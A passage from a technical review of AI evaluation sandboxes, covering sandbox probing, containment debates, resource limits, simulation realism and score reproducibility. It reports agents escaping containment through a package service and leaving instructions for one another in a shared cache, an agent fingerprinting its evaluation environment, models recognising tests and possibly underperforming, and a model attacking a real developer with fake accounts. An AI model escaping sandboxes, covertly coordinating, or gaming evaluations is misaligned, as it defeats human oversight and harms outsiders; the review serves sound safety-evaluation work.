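The most useful finding was that the container's environment variables included keys, network addresses and hashes. The researchers then reviewed whether the container needed them. Dyff already ran untrusted code under gVisor and blocked nearly all network traffic, but neither measure hides values that the platform itself passes into the container.

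Most of the other information the tests could read described only the container and was of little use for reaching the host. A test marked "accessed" is therefore a reason to look more closely, but doesn't necessarily mean the sandbox is unsafe. On a research laptop without a sandbox, all the communication tests succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

Some of the "denied" results are weaker than they look. To avoid damaging the platform, the researchers replaced the riskier actions with indirect checks, such as testing whether the code had permission to change a file instead of trying to change it. They also counted a test as denied if it failed to return the expected result, which a bug in the test could cause. The laptop trial rules out such a bug for the communication tests, since the same code worked on the laptop.

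Rabin and colleagues also asked three small Code Llama models to write the tests. On average, only 16% of the replies were valid code, rising to 40% after the researchers removed the surrounding explanations. Most of the valid programs still couldn't run as written because of missing imports and similar faults, so the researchers used their handwritten tests. Probes also need checking for such faults, because a program that crashes before it tries anything provides no evidence about the sandbox.

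### Why passing the probes doesn't prove containment

Probes cover only the routes their designers thought of. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that SandboxEval's 51 tests leave out other kinds of attack. None of the tests looks for unknown flaws in a service the sandbox is allowed to use, and Dyff's network rules still permit traffic to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. In OpenAI's containers without direct internet access, SandboxEval's communication tests would probably all have failed to connect, as intended, but the route through the package service would have remained.

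According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the package service failed on 6 July, after the rebuild. But about 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same service.

A probe also tries one thing and stops. The ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found each other spent days sharing techniques and building on one another's results. Running the same probe 1,000 times doesn't imitate that. If every probe passes, evaluators can conclude only that these particular actions failed in this configuration on that day.

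Evaluators of capable agents therefore also need people or programs that search for new weaknesses, and monitoring that can stop a run. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But this is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for. In June, responders did get an alert but let the run continue.

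### Is better sandboxing enough?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discusses this dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), a post in which he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His summary of the events is scathing about OpenAI's security team. He points out that an internal team saw an agent posting messages in May and did nothing, and that OpenAI rebuilt the package service in July without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel.

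Mistakes like these support the view that the problem is bad sandboxes rather than sandboxing itself. Coder's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the question, argues in TechRadar that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such incidents could happen and didn't take basic precautions. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, also wants stronger sandboxes, and his research group has published designs for them. But in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he cautions that outsiders can't fully verify the companies' accounts, which makes it hard to be sure what a better sandbox would have stopped.

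Others doubt that a stronger boundary will hold. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, expects an ordinary virtual machine to fail against an agent with strong cyber skills. Green notes that OpenAI paused some of its training again in late September, after an agent contacted a remote chatbot. By then the company had spent two months tightening its network controls.

Agents can also influence each other without escaping their sandboxes. Willison (2026) quotes Green's observation that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and that these changed what other agents did. Green compares this to a computer worm, which spreads by making each infected machine infect others, and warns that personal agents could spread instructions through email or shared documents in the same way. A stronger kernel boundary wouldn't prevent this, because the messages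 travel through services the agents are supposed to use.

OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the harness and instructions of its public products. Evaluators can't always rely on such safeguards, because they often remove them to find out what a model can do. Anthropic accepts that removing them is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

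Much of the disagreement depends on what people count as sandboxing. If the term includes network rules, logins and shared services, better sandboxing would very probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and removing the package service would have closed the main route in OpenAI's. For the file-saving task, a hardened sandbox with no network, secrets or shared services is probably enough, because the model writes its function in a single attempt and can't study a failed escape and try again.

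Evaluators have much less reason to rely on a sandbox when an agent can find new software flaws, works for days and needs outside services. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. For such an agent, evaluators should assume that the sandbox may fail and should limit the damage a failure could do, for instance by keeping valuable systems off the surrounding network and giving someone on call the authority to stop the run.

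## Does the sandbox change what is measured?

The controls that protect the host and the network can also change the score. A correct program may run out of memory, a task may lack the internet access it would have in real life, and a model that detects the sandbox may behave differently.

### Limits on memory and time

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that began when Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster killed a container as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended resources, so a momentary jump in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's sandbox provider tolerated such jumps.

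Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Three of the settings show the pattern.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No cap | 0.5% | About 6 percentage points higher |

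Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must have helped the agent solve more tasks. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing the usual data-science packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

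The effect was smaller on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container is stopped, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so chance alone can produce gaps of that size.

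Time limits can matter even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, and found that over half of the failed attempts had ended in a timeout. They then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal limit. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's agent software, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic agent. The longer limit closed most of that gap, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed.

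A sandbox restriction can shift the result of a safety evaluation in either direction. In the earlier example of 100 file-saving programs, 90 worked and 30 of those were insecure, which gave a conditional vulnerability rate of one third. Suppose 20 of the 60 secure programs clean file names with a library that the sandbox lacks. Those 20 crash, leaving 70 working programs, and the rate rises to 30/70, or 43%, although the model wrote the same code. If 20 of the insecure programs had needed the library instead, the rate would have fallen to 10/70, or 14%.

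Unsupported system calls can have the same effect. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor returns a "not implemented" error for several specialised calls, including one for fast input and output. A correct program that depends on such a call would fail under gVisor but might run normally in a microVM.

### Telling a model failure from an executor failure

Evaluators should first run the reference solution in a fresh sandbox with the same limits. If it fails, the model's failures on that task can't be used to judge the model. *ORACLE* (2026) describes a small version of this check, in which the researchers grade two known-correct software patches before trusting a set of runs.

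The sandbox has to be fresh because the reference solution changes files too. The scorer in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* runs the reference solution in the agent's own environment and doesn't undo the changes, so a harness that scores the attempt after the session ends would grade the reference solution's work.

Resource limits should leave more room than the reference solution needs, because it goes straight to the answer, while an agent has to explore and recover from mistakes. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, they found resource or other environment problems in 29% of those 28. They raised the tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed, which is still only a minimum for an agent.

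If the reference solution passes, evaluators can repeat the failed attempts with looser limits.

| Reference solution, original limits | Failed attempts, looser limits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not yet informative | The task or executor is broken, or the limits are too tight |
| Barely passes | Succeed | The limits are too tight |
| Passes easily | Succeed | The model can solve the task, but less efficiently than the reference solution |
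| Passes easily | Fail | The model probably can't solve the task, or the scorer rejects valid answers |

Repeating only the failures introduces a bias. If a model solves a task half the time, about half of its failures will succeed on a second try even if the limits stay the same. For a single program, evaluators can avoid this by running the saved program again, so that only the limits change. With an agent, they need to repeat the failures under both the old and the new limits and compare the two success rates. The repeats are for diagnosis and shouldn't replace the original score.

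*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a case where longer time limits did not help. The same five Terminal-Bench tasks timed out during testing with two different agent programs, at every level of model effort. The researchers reran the five tasks for one configuration with one-hour limits, and the tests timed out again. This suggests a fault in the tasks or the test environment, but only running the reference solutions would confirm or rule that out.

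In some cases, a person needs to read the transcripts. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) suggests running a task five times and looking for a common pattern in the failures. In one example, GPT-5 kept opening an interactive text editor that it couldn't operate. Evaluators then have to decide whether the task was hard or unfair.

Evaluators should also decide before the run which failures count against the model. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) counts timeouts and out-of-memory crashes as agent failures but replaces runs that infrastructure problems interrupted. Its table for eight agents lists 768 scored runs, plus 215 that ended in failed model requests and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled. Counting memory crashes against the agent is fair only if the reference solution fits comfortably within the same memory limit.

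*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage computer infrastructure, retries runs that fail during setup. Once the agent starts work, the benchmark scores any damage the agent causes, so an agent can't get another try by breaking its own environment. *SpecPath* (2026) sorts failures by a fixed sequence of rules and reports how many runs it excluded, so readers can judge whether the exclusions could have changed the result.

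### Tasks without a network

An agent without an internet connection can't read online documentation, install a missing package or look up an answer. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that disables internet access for every task, apart from calls to the model, so the container image has to include every package and tool that agents might need.

Whether a sandbox's restrictions make a test less realistic depends on the task. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to each project's code history and restricted the internet, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A programmer who faces a new bug can't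 look up the fix either, so in this respect the restricted test is closer to real work. But Cursor made both changes at once, and part of the drop may come from losing legitimate help such as documentation.

A blocked connection can hide behaviour that a safety evaluation is meant to measure. If an agent tries to send a stolen password to an outside server, the scorer can count the attempt as unsafe, but evaluators won't learn what the agent would have done after succeeding.

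Some evaluations therefore keep an internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* gives examples from its own work, such as testing how agents respond to hostile web content. The institute also allowed internet access in its July 2026 cyber evaluations, and Willison quotes its statement that this was deliberate. During one of them, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

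### What an agent learned from inside a sandbox

AISI also tested how much an agent could find out about its surroundings. It placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told the agent to learn as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed. At first, the sandbox could contact only the internal services that handled the agent's model calls.

The agent identified AISI, worked out an employee's full name and recognised the cloud provider. It also found out how the system routed its model calls, and used a list of more than a thousand model names to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. Many of the clues were ordinary configuration details, such as network names and security certificates. AISI tried to remove clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information in other ways.

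AISI had told OpenClaw to investigate, which an agent busy with an ordinary task might never do. But OpenClaw concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, and an agent that realises this may behave better than usual or perform badly to hide an ability. Removing every clue may not solve the problem, because an empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

This matters much less for the file-saving task, where only the prompt can reveal the test.

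### Executed code and invented outputs

The word "sandbox" sometimes means an environment where no code runs. In ToolEmu, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe it, GPT-4 reads the specifications of an agent's tools and makes up their outputs. If the agent asks to delete a file, the emulator can report that the file is gone, although the file never existed.

| | Sandbox that executes code | Emulator that invents outputs |
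|---|---|---|
| Safety | Depends on the isolation | The agent's commands never reach a real system |
| Fidelity | Real results from the installed software, but outside services may be missing | Can imitate almost any service, but every result is a guess |
| Typical error | A crash, a timeout or a missing package | A plausible reply that doesn't match what the action would have changed |

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of such guesses in *EnvSimBench*. They gave seven models 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, along with the current data and the tool's source code. The models predicted the tool's reply and the data after the call, and the researchers compared these predictions with real execution. The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when a call left it unchanged, but only 10% to 23% of the time when the call changed it. Accuracy was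 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five.

Among calls with three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. An agent could not notice the error in those cases.

The test was strict in some ways. A single wrong field counted as a failure, some fields contained times that nobody could predict without running the code, and the models ran without extended reasoning. It was easier than real emulation in another way, because the models received the correct data before every call, while an emulator that works only from the conversation also has to remember every earlier change.

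An emulator would be a poor way to test the file-saving function, because it might report a successful save without working out where a hostile filename would place the file. The score depends on that location.

Evaluators can also write a program that imitates the service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares 14 such simulated tools with their real versions in Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded interactions. Each simulated tool started from the same state as the real one. The simulated replies scored about three times as high on two measures of textual similarity to the real replies as a baseline that gave generic error messages. Such a program takes more work to prepare than a language model, but its errors are easier to reproduce and repair.

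### When a model notices the simulation

Emulation lets evaluators study harmful choices without endangering anyone. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises in which a language model generated the tool results. They measured how often each model attacked people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%.

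A model's suspicions about its situation can distort these figures. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack more readily because nothing real seems to be at stake, and the test will overestimate the danger. The test will underestimate the danger if the model holds back because it thinks evaluators are checking its alignment.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. This makes Astra's attack rate hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models mentioned this much more often and rarely or never delivered an attack, so they may be better aligned or just better at recognising the test.

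A model's claim that its target is simulated doesn't fully explain why it attacks. In a re-creation of the July incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

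Simulations are still fairly easy to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models saw pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety test and one from real use, and chose the more realistic one. If the models couldn't tell them apart, they would choose the simulated one about half the time. They chose it 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% with Opus 4.8. Having the simulator revise each action using criticism from a copy of the model under test raised the rates to 26% and 7%.

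The task, as well as the environment, can reveal that a run is a test, since few real users give a coding agent an obvious chance to commit sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports simulated runs of ordinary tasks that were nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but its sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 ordinary coding sessions with less success. Their best single method won less than 20% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

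Greater realism also changed the test results. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models but fell for GPT-5.5. The realistic versions contained fewer blunt requests for harm and less of the pressure that had led GPT-5.5 to take drastic action.

### Choosing between realism and containment

Testing an agent on real services shows most accurately what it would do, but also lets it harm people outside the evaluation. Evaluators have to justify their choice of environment by what they want to learn. An offline sandbox is enough to test whether a model writes a secure file-saving function. A simulation is better for testing whether an agent would attack a stranger, because greater realism doesn't justify harming a real person.

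A simulation gives weaker evidence of good behaviour, because a model that refrains from an attack may have recognised the test. An attack is more informative, even if the model says that the target is simulated, because in July Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure.

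Evaluators can measure some effects of containment by running harmless tasks with and without a restriction, as Anthropic did with memory limits. They can then publish the difference alongside the safety result.

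## How reproducible are stub runs and live runs?

To measure the effect of a change, evaluators need to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. The generator's text, the program's behaviour, the verdict on each attempt, and the overall score may each differ from one run to the next.

A program's text, its behavior, its verdict and the run's total of unsafe programs can vary separately. In the file-saving task, two functions with different variable names may behave identically. A function that rejects a hostile file name behaves differently from one that saves the file under a safe name, but both deserve the verdict "safe". Two runs can each end with 20 unsafe programs out of 100 even though different tasks failed. Exactly the same program can pass one day and fail the next.

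### What a stub leaves open

A stub fixes only the text. The executor still has to run the program, and its surroundings can change the result.

| What can change | Effect on the file-saving task | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A file name that includes the time differs in every run | Give the program a fixed, simulated time |
| Random seed | The program picks different random names, or handles files in a different order | Set the seeds, and check properties of the result instead of exact values |
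| Unpinned packages | A new version of a library cleans file names differently | List the exact version of every package, install them once in the container image, and always use that image |
| Parallel load | A program that normally takes 8 seconds reaches a 10-second limit on a busy machine | Reserve processor time and memory for each attempt, cap the number of simultaneous attempts, and leave a wide margin in the time limit |
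| Leftover state | A file from an earlier attempt already has the name the program wants | Start every attempt in a fresh sandbox and reset any outside service |

The clock can change a verdict even when the scorer ignores dates. Suppose a prepared function adds the time in seconds to each file name to keep uploads from overwriting each other. The test saves two files called notes.txt and expects to find both. If both calls fall within the same second, the later file replaces the earlier one and the function fails; otherwise it passes. With a frozen clock it fails every time, which is the right verdict because the function can overwrite files.

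Seeds are harder to control completely. A program usually calculates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. Python also hashes text differently each time it starts, which can change the order in which a program goes through a set of file names. Setting `PYTHONHASHSEED` to a fixed number prevents this variation. Neither seed affects numbers that a program requests directly from the operating system, for instance to make a password.

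Fresh state has to include everything the tests read or change, so *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build and update web applications, runs each browser test in a new browser session.

Evaluators can check these remedies by running each prepared program many times. If a fault changes the verdict in 5% of runs, 20 repeats have a 64% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 100 repeats have a 99% chance. The repeats should run under the same load as a real evaluation, because a program that times out under that load may finish in time on an idle machine.

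Code from a live model may behave differently from one execution to the next because the program itself has a flaw. For example, a function might check that a path is safe and then open it in a separate step. An attack on this function works only if another process changes the path between the two steps. Evaluators should run such a program several times and label it unsafe if any execution writes outside the allowed folder.

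When a language model does the scoring, verdicts can vary even if the program's behaviour doesn't. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* describes evaluations at Airbnb in which the same judge's scores drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data. Airbnb now stores each score and reuses it when the sample, output, judge configuration and metric are unchanged. This makes the scores repeatable, but it also preserves any mistake the judge made the first time.

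### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

A live model's answers normally vary because the software picks tokens at random. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt often still gives different text because the probabilities can change slightly between runs.

The reason is rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision, so they round the result of each addition, and the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ loses the 0.1 in the rounding, so subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

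A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch because this is much faster than handling them one at a time. The software splits long sums between parts of the chip, and it splits them differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the chip might calculate (a + b) + (c + d) for one request but add the same numbers from left to right for four. Rounding can make these two sums differ slightly, so a user's result can depend on how busy the server is.

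The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, leaving a different token with the highest score. The rest of the answer then diverged because the model was continuing from different text.

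Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

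Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because the parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. It argues that none of the calculations a model normally uses to generate text depend on which part finishes first. The lab seems right about the main cause, but there are exceptions. On an NVIDIA H100 chip, Qi and colleagues got different texts from the same prompt even when the server processed it alone. The variation disappeared when they turned off one of the chip's default software components. Evaluators who run their own model should therefore test whether its output repeats, even with a batch of one.

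A change in the text doesn't always affect the score. Across Qi and colleagues' tests, ordinary batching produced the same complete text in only 52.59% of comparisons. But in 188 requests that required a function call, changing the batch altered the call in only two.

Agents are more sensitive because one changed command can change everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and agent program ten times each, both at temperature zero and at the models' recommended temperatures. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation of the scores (roughly how far a run's score typically falls from the average) exceeded 1.5 points for some agents. For one agent, it was 0.7 points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 at zero.

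### What deterministic inference costs

Several research teams have built servers that return the same text for the same request. Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant calculations, which split every sum the same way for any batch size, so the software can't choose the fastest split. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) instead generates text in the usual way, rechecks it in fixed-size groups, and redoes any tokens that differ. CoRun and BlockLock keep the fast calculations but control the shape of the batch.

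| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Batch-invariant calculations | Thinking Machines Lab: 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. Gond and colleagues: 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues: up to 74% fewer |
| LLM-42 | About 2% fewer tokens per second when one request in eleven has to be repeatable |
| CoRun | 32.6 milliseconds per generation step, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant calculations |
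| BlockLock | 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch |

The table's figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the teams used different models, chips and workloads, and each tested its own method. When Qi and colleagues built their own version of CoRun's method, it took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. The figure for LLM-42 is also too favourable for an evaluation, where every request may need to be repeatable. When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was still faster in seven of eight workloads than the existing deterministic mode of SGLang, a popular model server.

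*EigenAI* (2026) reports that response time increased by only about 1.8% with specially written calculations and a fixed set of software. This figure comes from the system's own developers, but it suggests that much of the slowdown elsewhere comes from calculations that nobody has optimised yet.

Zhao and colleagues promise the same text only when the model weights, hardware, software, number format and division of the model between chips all stay the same. Another laboratory with newer chips may therefore get different answers. Someone who uses a model through a company's API usually can't control how the server does its calculations.

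Setting the temperature to zero also changes what evaluators measure. One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. In a safety evaluation, a model that usually writes the safe version of a function but sometimes writes an unsafe one might look safe at temperature zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

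### When the provider removes the setting

Evaluators are losing control over sampling settings for Claude models. Anthropic's *API versions* confirms that version 2026-10-21 removes temperature, top_p and top_k (which limits sampling to a fixed number of the most likely tokens). A request that includes any of them returns an error on every model. Inspect has therefore stopped sending these settings to Anthropic and logs a warning if an evaluator tries to use one.

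Anthropic introduced the restrictions in stages. Its *Release Notes* for August 2025 told users of Claude Opus 4.1 to set either temperature or top_p, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 rejected any non-default value.

An old evaluation file that sets the temperature to zero still runs in the updated version of Inspect, but the model uses its default sampling instead. A change in the score could then come from the different sampling rather than the model, and the only sign may be a warning in the log.

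The API version doesn't identify a version of the model, because the same API version can serve many models. Anthropic promises to preserve the existing inputs and outputs within each API version so programs keep working, but the answers from any one model can still change.

### Models that change or disappear

A dated model name protects against a switch to a newer model, but the provider can still change the software around the model without telling users. It might adopt a faster calculation method, adjust a safety classifier or add hidden instructions.

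Providers announce some of the changes that affect live runs. Anthropic's *Release notes* announce that from 3 November 2026, text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark on certain platforms. Text watermarks often slightly change which of several likely tokens the software picks, so answers from October and November may not be fully comparable, even under the same model name. Whether this affects the safety of generated code is an open question. Evaluators who have logged the date of each request can look for a difference.

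Running a fixed set of tasks every few weeks can reveal larger changes but not their cause, because the user sees only the answers.

Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders can't generate new answers from it. They can still use saved generations, but they can't sample the model again to check whether those answers were typical. This is much less of a problem for models with downloadable weights, since anyone who keeps the files and suitable software can run them again.

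### How much a score moves between reruns

Scores vary between live runs even when the model and its settings stay the same. *EvoWeb* reports three complete runs of several Claude and GPT models through their official APIs. The standard deviation of the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet and Opus were only 0.001 apart in the main results, so those results don't show which is better. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

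Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks. The model always writes unsafe code for 10 of them, half the time for 20, and never for the other 70. The expected number of unsafe programs is 10 + (20 × 0.5) = 20, or a rate of 20%. The actual number varies between runs because of the 20 tasks where the model writes unsafe code half the time.

Only the results of the 20 uncertain tasks can change between reruns. Each result counts as 1 if the program is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, with equal chances, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variances of independent results add up, so the total has a variance of 20 × 0.25 = 5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, √5, or about 2.2 programs. With 100 tasks, that is about 2.2 percentage points.

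If the evaluators make five attempts per task and average the results, the variance of each uncertain task falls to 0.25/5 = 0.05. The total variance is then 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the standard deviation between reruns is 1.0 point.

### Why more attempts don't replace more tasks

These figures describe reruns of the same 100 tasks. Evaluators usually want to know how the model would do on similar tasks outside the benchmark, so the choice of tasks is another source of error. A different set of 100 might include 14 tasks that always lead to unsafe code, or only 6.

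Miller treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection and gives a formula for the standard error, the likely size of the error in the estimated rate:

SE = √((*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of attempts per task. *B* is the variance in unsafe rates between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task.

In the example, *B* is the average of the squared rates minus the square of the average rate:

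*B* = (10 × 1² + 20 × 0.5² + 70 × 0²)/100 − 0.2² = 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11

*W* is (20 × 0.25)/100 = 0.05. With one attempt per task, the standard error is √((0.11 + 0.05)/100) = 0.04, or 4.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 12% to 28%.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard deviation between reruns | Standard error for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
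| 100 | 1 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1.0 point | 3.5 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0 | 3.3 points |
| 500, in the same proportions | 1 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

More attempts per task reduce only *W*/*K*. They give a more accurate unsafe rate for each of the 100 tasks, but no information about tasks outside the benchmark. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks and one attempt at each of 500 tasks both produce 500 programs, and their scores are equally stable between reruns, but using 500 tasks halves the standard error.

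Treating the five attempts at each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results would give a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 3.5, as if the benchmark had 500 tasks.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how contributors to Inspect Evals can choose the number of attempts, *K*. They run 100 randomly chosen samples ten times each to estimate *B* and *W*, then pick a *K* that makes *W*/*K* much smaller than *B*. In the example above, *W*/*K* is less than half of *B* with a single attempt, so more attempts help little.

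The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. BaxBench repeats each application in 14 frameworks, and a model that misunderstands an application may get it wrong in several of them. Miller recommends calculating the standard error by groups of related tasks. For one reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A more basic problem for safety evaluations is that experts often choose tasks because they are dangerous or difficult. The standard error then measures uncertainty about the model's performance on other tasks chosen that way, not on everyday programming.

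### When repeated attempts do help

Extra attempts are more useful for comparing two runs on the same tasks, such as before and after a change to the harness, because the choice of tasks affects both runs equally. With one attempt per task, the difference between two runs in the example has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.2, or about 3.2 points. With five, it is 1.4 points.

Small differences still take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. A statistical test comparing one run of each system doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a test can correctly find a difference between those two runs without establishing that the systems differ.

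When two models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each task, then averaging those differences. If both models have a standard error of 4.0 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, this reduces the standard error of the difference from 5.7 to 4.0 points without any additional runs.

Repeated attempts also show how consistent a model is. In the example, the average unsafe rate is 20%, which is the risk for a user who asks once. Over five attempts, the model writes unsafe code every time on 10.6% of the tasks and at least once on 29.4%, which is the rate that matters to an attacker who can keep asking.

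Running the model at temperature zero would hide this distinction. Suppose the output then repeated perfectly, and 10 of the 20 uncertain tasks always led to unsafe code while the other 10 never did. The rate would still be 20%. The standard deviation between reruns would be zero, but the standard error for new tasks would be 4.0 points however many attempts the evaluators made. If all 20 tasks always led to safe code instead, the measured rate would fall to 10%.

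### Repeatable results and valid results

A stub, a set of replayed answers or a faulty scorer can produce the same score a thousand times, so repeatable output isn't necessarily valid evidence about a model. Repeatability helps evaluators find the cause of a change, but they need other evidence that the score measures what they think it measures.

Live results can be useful without repeating exactly, as long as another team can tell ordinary variation from a real disagreement. Teams often lack the information to do this. Abbas and colleagues check new versions of an evaluation by running leading models and comparing the results with the original ones. They investigate differences of more than 5%, which are fairly common because the original researchers often haven't published the temperature or the exact service they used. Chance can also produce such differences. In the 100-task example,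 two properly conducted runs with one attempt per task differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time.

A report on a live evaluation should therefore publish the full log, including the raw replies and the settings the model actually used, along with:

- the number of tasks, the attempts per task, and any verdicts left out of the score
- the standard error, how the evaluators calculated it, and whether it covers new tasks or only reruns
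- the API version and the dates of the run
- for a model on the evaluators' own machines, the exact weights, server software, chips and number format
- the versions of the scorer and tasks (Inspect Evals asks contributors to raise a task's version number whenever a change could affect results)

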